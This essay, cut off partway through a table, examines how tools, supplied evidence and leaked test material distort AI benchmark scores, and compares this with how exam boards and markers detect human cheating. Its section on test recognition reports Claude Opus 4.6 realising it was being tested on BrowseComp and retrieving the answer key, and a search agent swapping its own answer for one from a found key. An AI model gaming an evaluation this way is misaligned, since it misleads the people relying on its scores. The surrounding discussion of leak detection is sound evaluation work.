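Ying and colleagues suggest that models often abandon a workable line of reasoning when they receive documents, then fail to build a new one from the evidence. Another possible explanation is that some models did not receive all the relevant text. Some couldn't take in all the papers, so the researchers cut long texts to 30,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end. This could have removed a theorem in the middle of a paper from a condition that should have included it. If the limit applied to all the papers together, adding irrelevant papers would also have pushed out relevant text.

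The 14 models averaged 55.9% without any documents, which is surprisingly high because the students kept a question only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1 failed it three times without the concepts. A question that one model can't answer from memory may be easy for another, so examiners should measure every examinee's no-tool score instead of relying on a check they made while writing the questions.

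### Searching for an answer the model already has

A high no-tool score is a particular problem in a test of searching. BrowseComp, a benchmark from 2025, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions without tools, giving them four attempts at each and counting a question as correct if any attempt was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

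Counting the best of four attempts raises the score of a model that guesses. If all the questions were equally hard for MiniMax, it could have reached 44.5% by being right on only 14% of its individual attempts. But even 14% is high for questions that should require a long search.

On the same measure, search added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Their totals of 73.0% and 69.8% are close, but search accounted for much more of DeepSeek's.

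The researchers then tested what happens when searching can't succeed. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents, and removed every page that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant or misleading pages. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools but only 6.2% in this condition, and MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The agents did worse with useless search results than with no search at all, even though they could have ignored the results and answered from memory. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and the search histories give this some support. When the supporting pages were available, more than half of each model's queries were based on information that first appeared in its own reasoning rather than on a page it had retrieved. When a search returned a supporting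 page, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The two conditions also had different instructions. The prompt without tools included an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, while the usual search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and note uncertainty. An agent that follows the search prompt should be less likely to give an answer that no page supports, but it gets no credit for reporting that it found no evidence. The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% is therefore probably due to both bad search results and the change in prompt. Asking for a best guess in both conditions would help to separate the two effects.

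To test searching when memory can't help, the team wrote 335 questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from sources on news, films, video games, sport, earthquakes and software flaws, and the team left out famous events. One question asks for a program that has a security flaw and whose Canadian maker has a nesting bird in its name. Reviewers dropped a question if older pages could replace the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within half an hour.

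No model reached 2% on these questions without tools. With search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4) over four attempts. The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in its detailed results the drop ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but beat five of the others on the new questions.

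The scores could also have fallen because the new questions are harder. To check, the researchers asked people who hadn't written them to try questions from both tests, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is fairly good evidence that the agents' scores fell mostly because they could no longer rely on memory. The researchers acknowledge that all the agents used a single search service. If that service covers obscure recent pages badly, the scores will understate the agents' skill.

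Whether relying on memory is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A doctor who remembers the right antibiotic and looks it up to make sure is searching sensibly, but her search doesn't show how she would investigate a disease first described last month. Questions about recent facts test that ability better, although examiners have to keep writing new ones. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its search benchmark on changing knowledge because fixed questions are vulnerable to contamination.

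### Training a model to remember less

Examiners could also keep memory from affecting the comparison by using a model that has memorized few facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities in training text with labels such as PERSON184. They trained one model on the altered text and a matching model on the original.

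The models trained on altered text could recall almost no facts, but they were better than ordinary models at using evidence. In one experiment, a search system fetched Wikipedia passages for questions that people had typed into Google. The model trained on altered text got 44.9% right, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary one. It also declined to answer more often, on 19% of the questions compared with 11% for the ordinary model.

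These models were small, with at most about three billion parameters, and learned from far less text than commercial models do. They are also different models from the ones people use, so their scores can't show what GPT-5.2 would do without its memory. But the experiment suggests that learning facts can make a model worse at using the text it is given. This might partly explain why so many models did worse with documents in the study by Ying and colleagues.

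### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

An agent that answers wrongly after a search may never have found the evidence, or may have found it and drawn the wrong conclusion. The supplied-evidence condition gives a rough idea of how common each failure is. An examiner with a detailed record of the search can also tell which failure occurred on a particular question.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions. One question is who Kane Cornes's father is. The researchers altered a copy of Wikipedia so that no page gives the answer directly. The agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to their stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham. It can see each new name only after opening the previous person's page, so the record shows how far it got.

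A model may skip a page because it already knows what the page contains, so the researchers asked about each missing step separately, such as who Kane's brother is. They counted a model as having enough evidence if the pages it had read and the facts it knew together completed the chain. They also accepted other routes if a second model could answer the question from the pages alone.

GPT-5 had enough evidence for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. Qwen3-235B had enough for 72.5% and answered 21.5% correctly. A developer who saw only the final scores might try to improve Qwen's searching, although Qwen gathered evidence nearly as well as GPT-5.

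Song and colleagues also examined why models failed when they had enough evidence. Sometimes a model didn't use a fact it could recall when asked directly, which they call forgetting. Other times it could answer from the useful pages alone but not after a long search full of dead ends, which they call being led astray. Among the questions for which each model had enough evidence, Qwen forgot on 63% and was led astray on 19%, while GPT-5 forgot on 18% and was led astray on 33%.

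The method for deciding whether a model had enough evidence is imperfect. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly, although by this method it had enough evidence for only 16%. At least a third of its correct answers must have come from lucky guesses or from knowledge that the researchers' checks missed.

The WebDetective results suggest that combining evidence is the main difficulty. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, however, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, most of them newer, on BrowseComp-Plus and found that failed searches were the more common problem for five of them. Between 52% and 64% of each of these agents' errors occurred when it had found none of the documents that contained enough information for the answer. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had found at least one such document in 52% of its errors. Kimi and DeepSeek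 V4 Pro had almost the same score (69.2% and 68.6%), but better searching would help DeepSeek more, while Kimi would benefit more from better use of what it found.

Liu and colleagues counted a document as found even if the agent saw only an extract of about 400 words and never opened it. Some apparent failures to use evidence may therefore have occurred because the agent hadn't read the full document. When the researchers excluded runs that ended without an answer, the share of Kimi's errors caused by missing evidence fell from 48% to 24%.

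Strict marking can also make correct answers look like failures. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), 2,758 answers were marked wrong, and for 1,510 of them the model had read every necessary paragraph. The marking required an exact match, so some of those 1,510 answers were probably correct but worded differently.

### When a tool's output replaces reasoning

A better score with tools can hide worse reasoning. Suppose a question asks for the smallest value of $x + 1/x$ when $x$ is positive. A student can show that it is 2 by writing

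$$x + \frac{1}{x} = \left(\sqrt{x} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{x}}\right)^2 + 2$$

because a square is never negative and this one is zero when $x = 1$. A model with a code tool can instead try a million values of $x$ and report that the smallest result was 2. The answer is correct, but the calculation doesn't rule out a smaller result at some value the model didn't try.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is helpful but not enough. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a tool that runs Python code. On average, the tool raised the proportion of correct answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. The largest gain was o4-mini's, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

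Among solutions with correct answers, those written with the tool left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. An AI model that checks individual steps also gave them a lower average score (71.1, compared with 76.7). With the tool, the models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions.

The evidence that reasoning got worse with the tool is not very strong. GPT-5, used as a judge, chose the solutions written without the tool in 52.4% of comparisons on average, but for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 it more often chose those written with it. A good solution may also leave out a reference step because it takes another route. The researchers read 70 solutions and found that tool output had replaced reasoning in 54.3% of them, but they had picked the solutions that looked most suspicious on their other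 measures, so this figure doesn't show how common the problem is.

When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred its new solutions to the old ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions was more effective. The judge preferred the resulting solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy was 27.6%.

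A numerical search may be enough for an engineer who needs a minimum value to choose the thickness of a beam. But if the score is meant to show that a model can prove its answers, the examiner has to mark the proof too.

### Gaps that don't add up

The gaps between conditions can't always be treated as separate parts of a score, because the benefit of one tool can depend on whether another is available. Suppose an agent gets 60 questions right with no tools, 100 with only a search engine, 70 with only a calculator, and 130 with both. The search engine alone adds 40 correct answers and the calculator alone adds 10, but together they add 70 because some questions need both a fact and a calculation. The calculator adds 10 if the agent has no search engine and 30 if it does, and there is no reason to call either number its true value.

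Nor is the score with supplied evidence a ceiling. Xia points out that isolated passages may leave out neighbouring sentences or alternative names that help a reader of the full documents. An agent could then do better by searching, and the fraction of the benefit that it recovers would exceed 1. The fraction can also be negative. For the average scores in the study by Ying and colleagues, using the mixed papers as the tool condition, it would be

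$$\frac{51.2 - 55.9}{75.4 - 55.9} \approx -0.24$$

If supplying the evidence doesn't raise the score, the fraction has no useful meaning. An examiner who publishes the fraction should also publish the scores and the numbers of gains and losses.

### Models that do worse without their tools

A no-tool score is a poor baseline if the examinee has come to depend on the tool. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on worked solutions in which another model ran code. Before this training, the small model scored 54.3% without tools on a set of hard maths problems. Afterwards, it scored 53.5% with the code tool and 34.1% without it.

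The 19-point gap between the trained model's scores with and without the tool is a misleading measure of the tool's value, because the original model did slightly better with no tool at all. Without the tool, the trained model often still wrote programs, made up their output, and reached its length limit before giving an answer.

A tool can affect a model's score even if the model doesn't use it. A larger model scored 66.0% without a tool and 58.0% when offered one, although it almost never ran any code. The drop probably comes from the change in the prompt, but in a simple comparison it would count as harm from the tool.

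Tool training doesn't have to lower no-tool scores much. When Cheng and colleagues included solutions without code in the training, the small model's no-tool score fell only to 49.0%. The training method in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) changed no-tool scores on GSM8K by at most 0.3 points.

Training can also shrink the gap by improving the no-tool score. In *Tool-to-Self* (2026), the advantage from image tools peaked at 6.4 percentage points during training and then fell to 3.6, probably because the model was learning to do some of the tools' work itself. A small gap at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the tools were useless.

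To measure what a tool adds, an examiner should compare the score with the tool to the best available score without it, including the same model's score before it was trained to use tools. Similarly, a nurse who has used a calculator for 20 years may need some practice on paper before a no-calculator test gives a fair baseline.

### Evidence that gives away the method

Supplying evidence spares the examinee a search, but it can also make a question easier by showing which information is relevant. The concept lists in the study by Ying and colleagues revealed even more, because they included all the necessary theorems and formulas and nothing else. A model that received one already had part of a plan for the solution. Some of the 12.5-point retrieval loss may therefore come from having to choose a method rather than find information.

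The same could happen with the dorvane question. With only the fact sheet, the student has to work out how much pelticin will raise the level of dorvane in the blood. If the examiner also supplies the formula for the rise, the student has little left to do except arithmetic.

Supplying the evidence in stages makes this easier to detect. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, first gives models the right pages, then adds descriptions of where to look on them, and finally adds the facts themselves. The four models in this experiment had the most difficulty extracting the facts. A pharmacy school could give students a textbook chapter on how the body removes drugs, then the formula, then the formula with the numbers filled in, with the fact sheet available throughout. If most students succeed only once they have the formula, better search skills are unlikely to help them much.

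## Finding leaked questions and answers

In the invented test of 200 questions about drug interactions, a search engine raised the agent's score from 60 to 130. That gain would mean very little if the agent had found the answer key online. The 60 could be misleading too, because some of the questions may have been in the agent's training data. Leaks during a search are easier to find because they appear in the run's log. Training leaves no such log, so outsiders usually have to infer a leak from the model's answers.

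### Questions a model saw in training

A developer can search its own training data for the text of a test and delete any matches. Some benchmarks include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that makes copies easy to find. The string works only if everyone who reposts the test keeps it, and Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 describes this kind of cleaning as "not an exact science". The model scored 99.79% without tools on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Anthropic was concerned that contamination had inflated the score. The competition took place in February and the model's training data ran to May, so solutions could have appeared online in time to be included.

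People who can't see the training data can compare a model's scores on old and new questions, as researchers did with GSM8K. They can also ask the model for details of the test that it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI tried this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it released in 2024. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix, which hidden tests then check.

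OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. GPT-5 had the original fix and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each of the three models being tested reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems.

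Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 produced a fix for Django, a web framework, after a hint that the software shouldn't query the database when the username was missing. A good programmer could guess much of that fix from the hint. Gemini received only a problem's identification number and produced details of the description, the new code and the correct line numbers, which is very hard to explain except by memory.

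The models could learn the answers without seeing the benchmark, because the projects' later code and release notes are public. While working on another Django problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a certain option was probably added around version 4.1. The benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can work out a fix, and this model already had part of the answer, though a programmer who knew Django 4.1 might remember it too. Deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data wouldn't have prevented the leak.

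OpenAI doesn't estimate what share of the problems had leaked or how much the leaks raised scores. A leaked solution may also help a model that can't reproduce it word for word, so a model's failure to recite a fix wouldn't prove that the problem hadn't leaked.

### Faulty tests are a separate problem

The same audit found that many of the hidden tests reject correct work, which makes scores too low, the opposite effect of leaks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description didn't give that name. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

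OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could fairly solve any of them, a model with no leaked knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

A faulty test can also expose a leak. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In the Django problem, the tests required the new option although the description didn't specify it. A model is unlikely to pass a test like that unless it has memorized the original fix.

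OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended instead a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning produced fewer and milder signs of leaks and no model recited a complete fix.

### Answers that turn up in a search

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity in May and June 2025. They checked how often the agents retrieved copies of the benchmarks from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent reached a wrong answer by itself, then found the answer key and gave the answer listed there.

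The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the leaked questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points.

The effect on the total score depends on how many questions leaked and how much the leak helped. If a fraction $q$ of the questions leaked, and the agent gets a fraction $a_{\text{leak}}$ of these right with the leak and $a_{\text{blocked}}$ without it, the leak inflates the total by

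$$q\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{blocked}})$$

If 3% of the questions leaked and an agent scores 15 points higher on those questions, its overall score rises by $0.03 \times 15 = 0.45$ points. An agent that would have scored 40% without the leak would score 40.45%.

A leak of 3% of the questions is too small to change most comparisons between models. Han and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which beat o4-mini by 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The leak would have to add 73 points to o3's score on the leaked questions to account for that lead. A leak of this size could still reverse the order of two models half a point apart.

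The true inflation may well have been larger, because the researchers counted a leak only if a page's address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. When they restricted the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Some of the newer pages may have contained leaks, but others may just have been useful. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the 3% shouldn't be taken as typical of all agents.

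### Why leaked questions need a second run

Comparing an agent's accuracy on leaked and clean questions needs only one run, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the leak's effect if one group is harder. Suppose an agent gets 80% of the clean questions right. The leaked questions are harder, and it would get 60% of them right without the leak but gets 80% with it. Its accuracy is the same on both groups, so the leak appears to have had no effect, although it added 20 percentage points.

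This could easily happen in practice, because agents probably search for longer when a question is hard, which gives them more chances to find a leaked copy. The bias can also go the other way if people mostly repost easy questions.

Han and colleagues came across the problem with GPQA, where the agents did no better on the leaked questions than on the clean ones, and if anything slightly worse. But when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, one agent, Sonar Deep Research, did worse on the leaked questions, so the leak had been helping it.

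A rerun avoids this problem because it compares each question with itself. It can still mislead if the block also removes useful pages, or if the agent answers differently the second time by chance. The evaluator can deal with both by running each question several times and rerunning some clean questions with the same block. If accuracy falls by 15 points on the leaked questions and by 5 on the clean ones, the leak probably accounts for about 10 of the 15. If other copies of the answers are still online, the rerun will underestimate the leak's effect.

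### How much of the answer leaked

An agent's search can turn up a web address with a benchmark's name in it without the agent seeing an answer, so Wang and colleagues distinguished three levels of leak in their June 2026 study of medical tests. In metadata leakage, the search results include an address associated with test material, whether or not the agent opens the page. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the text of the question or the article the question was based on, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question and the answer together.

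The check for metadata leakage compares each page's address with a list of patterns. The list includes ordinary words such as "test" and "question", so a page about blood tests could match. The check for question-context leakage finds the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, and divides its length by the length of the question. A page with the complete question scores 1.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checked for leaked answers by comparing the question and answer with the retrieved text. It was told to report a leak only if the text contained long passages of the original question paired with the correct answer. A similar case about a patient of a different age didn't count, and neither did a medical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer.

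They published error rates only for this last detector. Its precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that were real leaks, was 100% on the Medbullets benchmark and about 95% on MedQA. Its recall, the share of real leaks that it flagged, was 83.3% on Medbullets. They didn't measure recall on MedQA because they checked only the flagged cases. These rates are rough, since the detector flagged only 39 search steps on MedQA and 10 on Medbullets.

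Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full search history is available. The table combines all the questions on which the detector found a leaked answer:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Correct without search | Correct with search | Correct where the answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 72% | 87% | 95% |
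| MMLU (medical questions) | 544 | 42 | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 28% | 41% | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 3 | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 73% | 76% | 89% |

Once an answer had leaked, the agent was right at least about 95% of the time on four of the six benchmarks. The 100% on Humanity's Last Exam comes from only three questions. A leaked key didn't always help immediately, because some websites list the options in a different order, so the letter they give for the correct answer is wrong. The agent sometimes noticed this after another step or two.

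The answers to about 24% of MedMCQA's questions leaked. The agent got about 85% of the other questions right. If the leaked questions were equally difficult, the leaks raised its score on them by about 10 points and its score on the whole test by about 2.4 points. But if it would have got only 72% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, as it did on the whole test without search, the leaks raised its overall score by about 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues assumed equal difficulty and didn't rerun the leaked questions with the answers blocked, so we can't tell from their results which figure is closer.

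Their largest estimate of inflation, 4% for Humanity's Last Exam, is probably too high. It matches the difference between the agent's total score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions with no detected leak of any kind. But only three of the 149 answers are known to have leaked. Even if the agent would have missed all three without the leaks, they added only 2 points. The rest of the difference may come from leaks the detector missed, or the questions with no detected leak may have been harder.

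A high leak rate can also have little effect on scores. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer 60 times. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. They would still be a serious problem for anyone using the search histories to study how the agent investigates a case.

### When the model recognises the test

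In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a search benchmark with 1,266 questions. The best result came from a system in which a lead agent hands work to other agents. An improved check flagged 11 questions that the system had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The system still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

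The inflation formula gives the same result. The 11 cases are 0.87% of the test, and the leak raised the score on them by 3/11, or 27 points, which adds 0.24 points to the overall score. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong without a rerun, the score would have dropped to 85.94%, and the leaks' effect would have looked nearly four times as large. Anthropic did mark three flagged answers from the best single agent wrong without a rerun. The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic also flagged 11 cases for the multi-agent version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five of those answers were still correct after a rerun.

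Anthropic reported that in two of the 11 Opus cases, the model had recognised the test and obtained its answers. This is more worrying than the effect on the score suggests. Most leaks happen when an agent looking for evidence comes across an answer, but an agent that realises it is taking a test can search for the answer key. The leak rate may therefore rise as models get better at recognising tests, even if no new copies appear online.

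### Preventing leaks and checking for them

A blocklist stops an agent from opening pages that the evaluator already knows about. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam has more than two dozen patterns, which cover dataset hosts, homework sites, particular blog posts, a forum thread and a post on X. Nobody could have predicted all of those when the test came out. Broad patterns catch more leaks but may also block useful pages, which makes the search task harder than it should be.

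Reviewing the logs can catch leaks on pages that nobody thought to block. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript from Humanity's Last Exam, checked the flagged ones by hand and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. An improved check later found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. Outsiders often can't review logs this way, because commercial research agents may provide only a summary and a list of web addresses.

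Wang and colleagues recommend replacing the live web with a fixed collection of pages, which the evaluator can search for the test questions before the test. The evaluator should also search for the articles that the questions came from. The agent Valyu, which uses curated sources such as the medical research database PubMed, had no detected leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are based on PubMed articles, it had 65 detected leaks by one count in the paper and 78 by another. A fixed collection also can't show how an agent handles the live web.

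Private questions protect against both training and search leaks as long as they stay private. The ARC Prize Foundation uses them for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the examinee works out the rule that turns one grid into another. Opus 4.6 scored 94% on the private puzzles in the first version of the test and about 69% on those in the harder second version. Anthropic had trained the model on the public puzzles from the first version, so a score on those would have been little evidence of how it handles new ones. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

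The best way to run a test on the open web is probably to use new or private questions, block the known copies, review every log and rerun any questions the review flags. The evaluator should then publish the number of flagged questions and the scores before and after the correction, because readers need those figures to judge a claim that the test was "decontaminated".

### How exam boards detect prior knowledge

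Exam boards usually have no log showing whether a person saw the questions in advance, and they can't make the person forget the questions and try again. They therefore look for unlikely patterns in the answers. ABIM (2024) found statistical anomalies in some results of its 2023 internal medicine certification exam, declared 62 results unreliable and required the physicians concerned to retake the exam. According to McDonald, the board also monitors online forums and AI tools for copies of its questions.

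Answering very quickly is one sign that an examinee has seen the questions before. *Detecting Suspect Examinees* (2017), by a testing company, describes examinees who know the questions in advance, recognise them and answer almost at once. But a cheat can easily get past a check on speed by waiting before each answer.

A believable pattern of right and wrong answers is harder to fake. An examinee who guesses on ten hard four-option questions will get them all right about once in a million attempts. If somebody gets all ten right but misses many easy questions, the board has good reason to investigate. GPT-5.2's success on 31 almost impossible programming problems was suspicious for much the same reason.

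In an ABIM study of this approach, Zhang and Zhu simulated examinees with prior knowledge. Their statistic was good at detecting low-ability examinees who got difficult questions right, but it missed many borderline examinees who did so and flagged too many others. Borderline examinees are the most likely to pass because of a few leaked answers.

If the board knows which questions may have leaked, it can estimate each person's ability once from the suspect questions and once from the secure ones. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* suggests retesting people whose estimates differ significantly with and without the suspect questions.

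Suppose Ruth takes an exam with 20 reused questions and 80 new ones, and other examinees find the two sets equally hard. She gets 18 of the reused questions right (90%) but only 40 of the new ones (50%). If she were equally good at both, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{80}\right)} \approx 0.12$$

where 0.58 is her overall score. The difference of 0.40 is about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in her favour for about six in every 10,000 honest examinees, so a board that tests 10,000 people should expect a few false alarms.

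This method compares leaked and clean questions. It was unreliable for AI agents because the two groups could differ in difficulty. A board can correct for this difference because thousands of other people have answered the same questions. AI evaluators could do something similar by checking how models without access to the leak perform on each group.

Exam boards may not know which questions leaked. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, simulated an exam in which some people knew a few answers beforehand. Two changes were especially useful for spotting the leaked questions. A leaked question became worse at separating strong examinees from weak ones, because some weak examinees now got it right. People who got one leaked question right also got the others right more often than their general ability would explain.

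When 10% of the examinees knew 11 of the 80 questions in advance, a combined measure detected all 11 and correctly cleared 95% of the other 69. It would therefore wrongly flag about three questions, so somebody would have to check each flagged question before dropping it from the exam. A leak to a handful of friends would change the statistics much less and be harder to detect.

Even solid evidence that a question leaked doesn't show who used it. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* points out that people with access to leaked questions may not benefit from them. This matters most when a board acts against a group. The organisers of the USMLE, the US licensing exam for doctors, found a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal. They invalidated the scores of a group of examinees and required them to take validation exams.

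Two Nepali doctors sued, alleging discrimination based on ethnicity and national origin. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed the case because the doctors had signed releases and, in any event, hadn't stated valid discrimination claims. Neither reason shows whether the statistics were right about either doctor.

A retest on new questions is the closest a board can come to rerunning an AI agent with the leak blocked. A retest is fairer than treating an unusual score as proof of cheating, but it is a less exact comparison than a rerun. The questions are different, and months may have passed since the first exam, so an honest doctor may have forgotten a good deal.

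## Establishing who did the work

New questions and a careful search for leaks wouldn't have stopped Ines, because her cousin could have answered questions nobody had seen before. Before relying on marks from unsupervised work, an examiner needs to know how often students get this kind of help and how often markers notice.

### How common contract cheating is

*How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education* (Newton, 2018) combined 71 survey samples covering 54,514 students, the oldest from 1978. Overall, 3.5% of students said they had paid someone to do an assignment for them, but in the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%. Students also admitted to more cheating of other kinds over the years, so the rise may not be specific to contract cheating.

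Newton argues that even these figures are probably too low. Most samples consisted of volunteers, and over half of the studies didn't report telling students that their answers were anonymous. In the 39 samples with enough information to calculate a response rate, only about 6% of eligible students responded. Students who have paid for an essay have good reason to ignore the survey, because they risk a severe penalty if their answers get out.

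A team led by the psychologist Guy Curtis tested how much Australian students underreport cheating by rewarding some of them for honesty. Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* describes the method, called "Bayesian truth serum". An answer scores well if it is more common than students predicted. Someone who has cheated tends to think others underestimate cheating, so should expect a truthful "yes" to score well. About two and a half times as many students confessed when they were rewarded for honesty. The team estimated that 7.9% of students had submitted work they bought.

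Ordinary surveys in Australia find that about 2% of students buy work. Bretag, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Academic integrity in Australian higher education*, report this 2% and another 4% who outsource work in some other way. The 6% often quoted for contract cheating in Australia combines both groups, so most of the students it counts never paid anyone.

All these figures count students rather than assignments. A student who bought one essay in three years counts the same as a student who bought every essay, so the share of assignments that students bought is probably lower than the share of students who bought at least one.

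### How often markers notice

In 2016 the historian Lisa Lines published an experiment in which academics graded 26 essays on the end of the Second World War, believing that students had written them. She had bought the essays from 13 ghostwriting websites. According to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), 18 of the 26 passed and two got the top grade. The plagiarism software Turnitin, which looks for copied text, flagged only three. The markers suspected nothing, although some essays contained clues, such as the ghostwriter's name in the file's "author" field.

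Not all bought work is this good. Dawson's *The prevention of contract cheating in an online environment* cites another Australian study in which most of the purchased assignments failed.

Lines's markers had no reason to look for cheating. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which were bought, and asked them to pick out the bought ones. The markers caught bought work 62% of the time (about 26 of 42 judgments) and correctly cleared honest work 96% of the time (about four false accusations in 98 judgments).

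Times Higher Education's *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers* lists the markers' most common reasons for suspecting a ghostwriter, which include failure to address the key questions, poor structure and too little psychological theory. These reasons are a little worrying, because a weak student could easily make all of these mistakes without help. A marker who relies on these signs will also miss a ghostwriter who answers the question well.

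The same two researchers then tested training in *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). Fifteen markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology each judged 20 assignments from their own course, six of which had been bought. In a three-hour workshop, they then argued over four of the assignments that had caused the most mistakes and learned which ones were genuine. Afterwards they judged 20 new assignments. The share of bought work they detected rose from 58% to 82%. The share of honest work they correctly judged to be honest went from 83% to 87%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

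The study had no comparison group without the workshop, so the practice of judging the first 20 assignments may have helped as much as the training. Results also varied widely between courses. Detection in marketing rose from 33% to 100%, but only two markers took part, so the 33% was four detections out of 12. The researchers also had to assume that the "honest" assignments, which students had volunteered, really were honest.

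Given the large difference between Lines's result and the later ones, a warning to markers is probably an easy and effective measure, but it can lead them to accuse honest students. The untrained markers in the larger study wrongly flagged 17% of the honest work. Lines's experiment couldn't show this problem because its markers suspected nobody.

### How many accused students are guilty

In both detection studies, 30% of the assignments were bought. The researchers needed that many to measure the detection rate accurately, but the share in real classes is probably far lower, which would make an accusation there more likely to be false than in the studies.

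Suppose students bought 6% of the assignments in a batch of 1,000, and the markers perform as they did in the pilot. They catch about 37 of the 60 bought assignments and wrongly flag 4% of the 940 honest ones, or about 38. They therefore accuse about 75 students, only about half of whom are guilty.

In general, if students bought a fraction $p$ of the work, and markers catch a fraction $s$ of it and clear a fraction $c$ of the honest work, the share of accusations that are correct is

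$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

The table gives this share for the three sets of markers:

| Markers | 2% bought | 6% bought | 30% bought |
|---|---|---|---|
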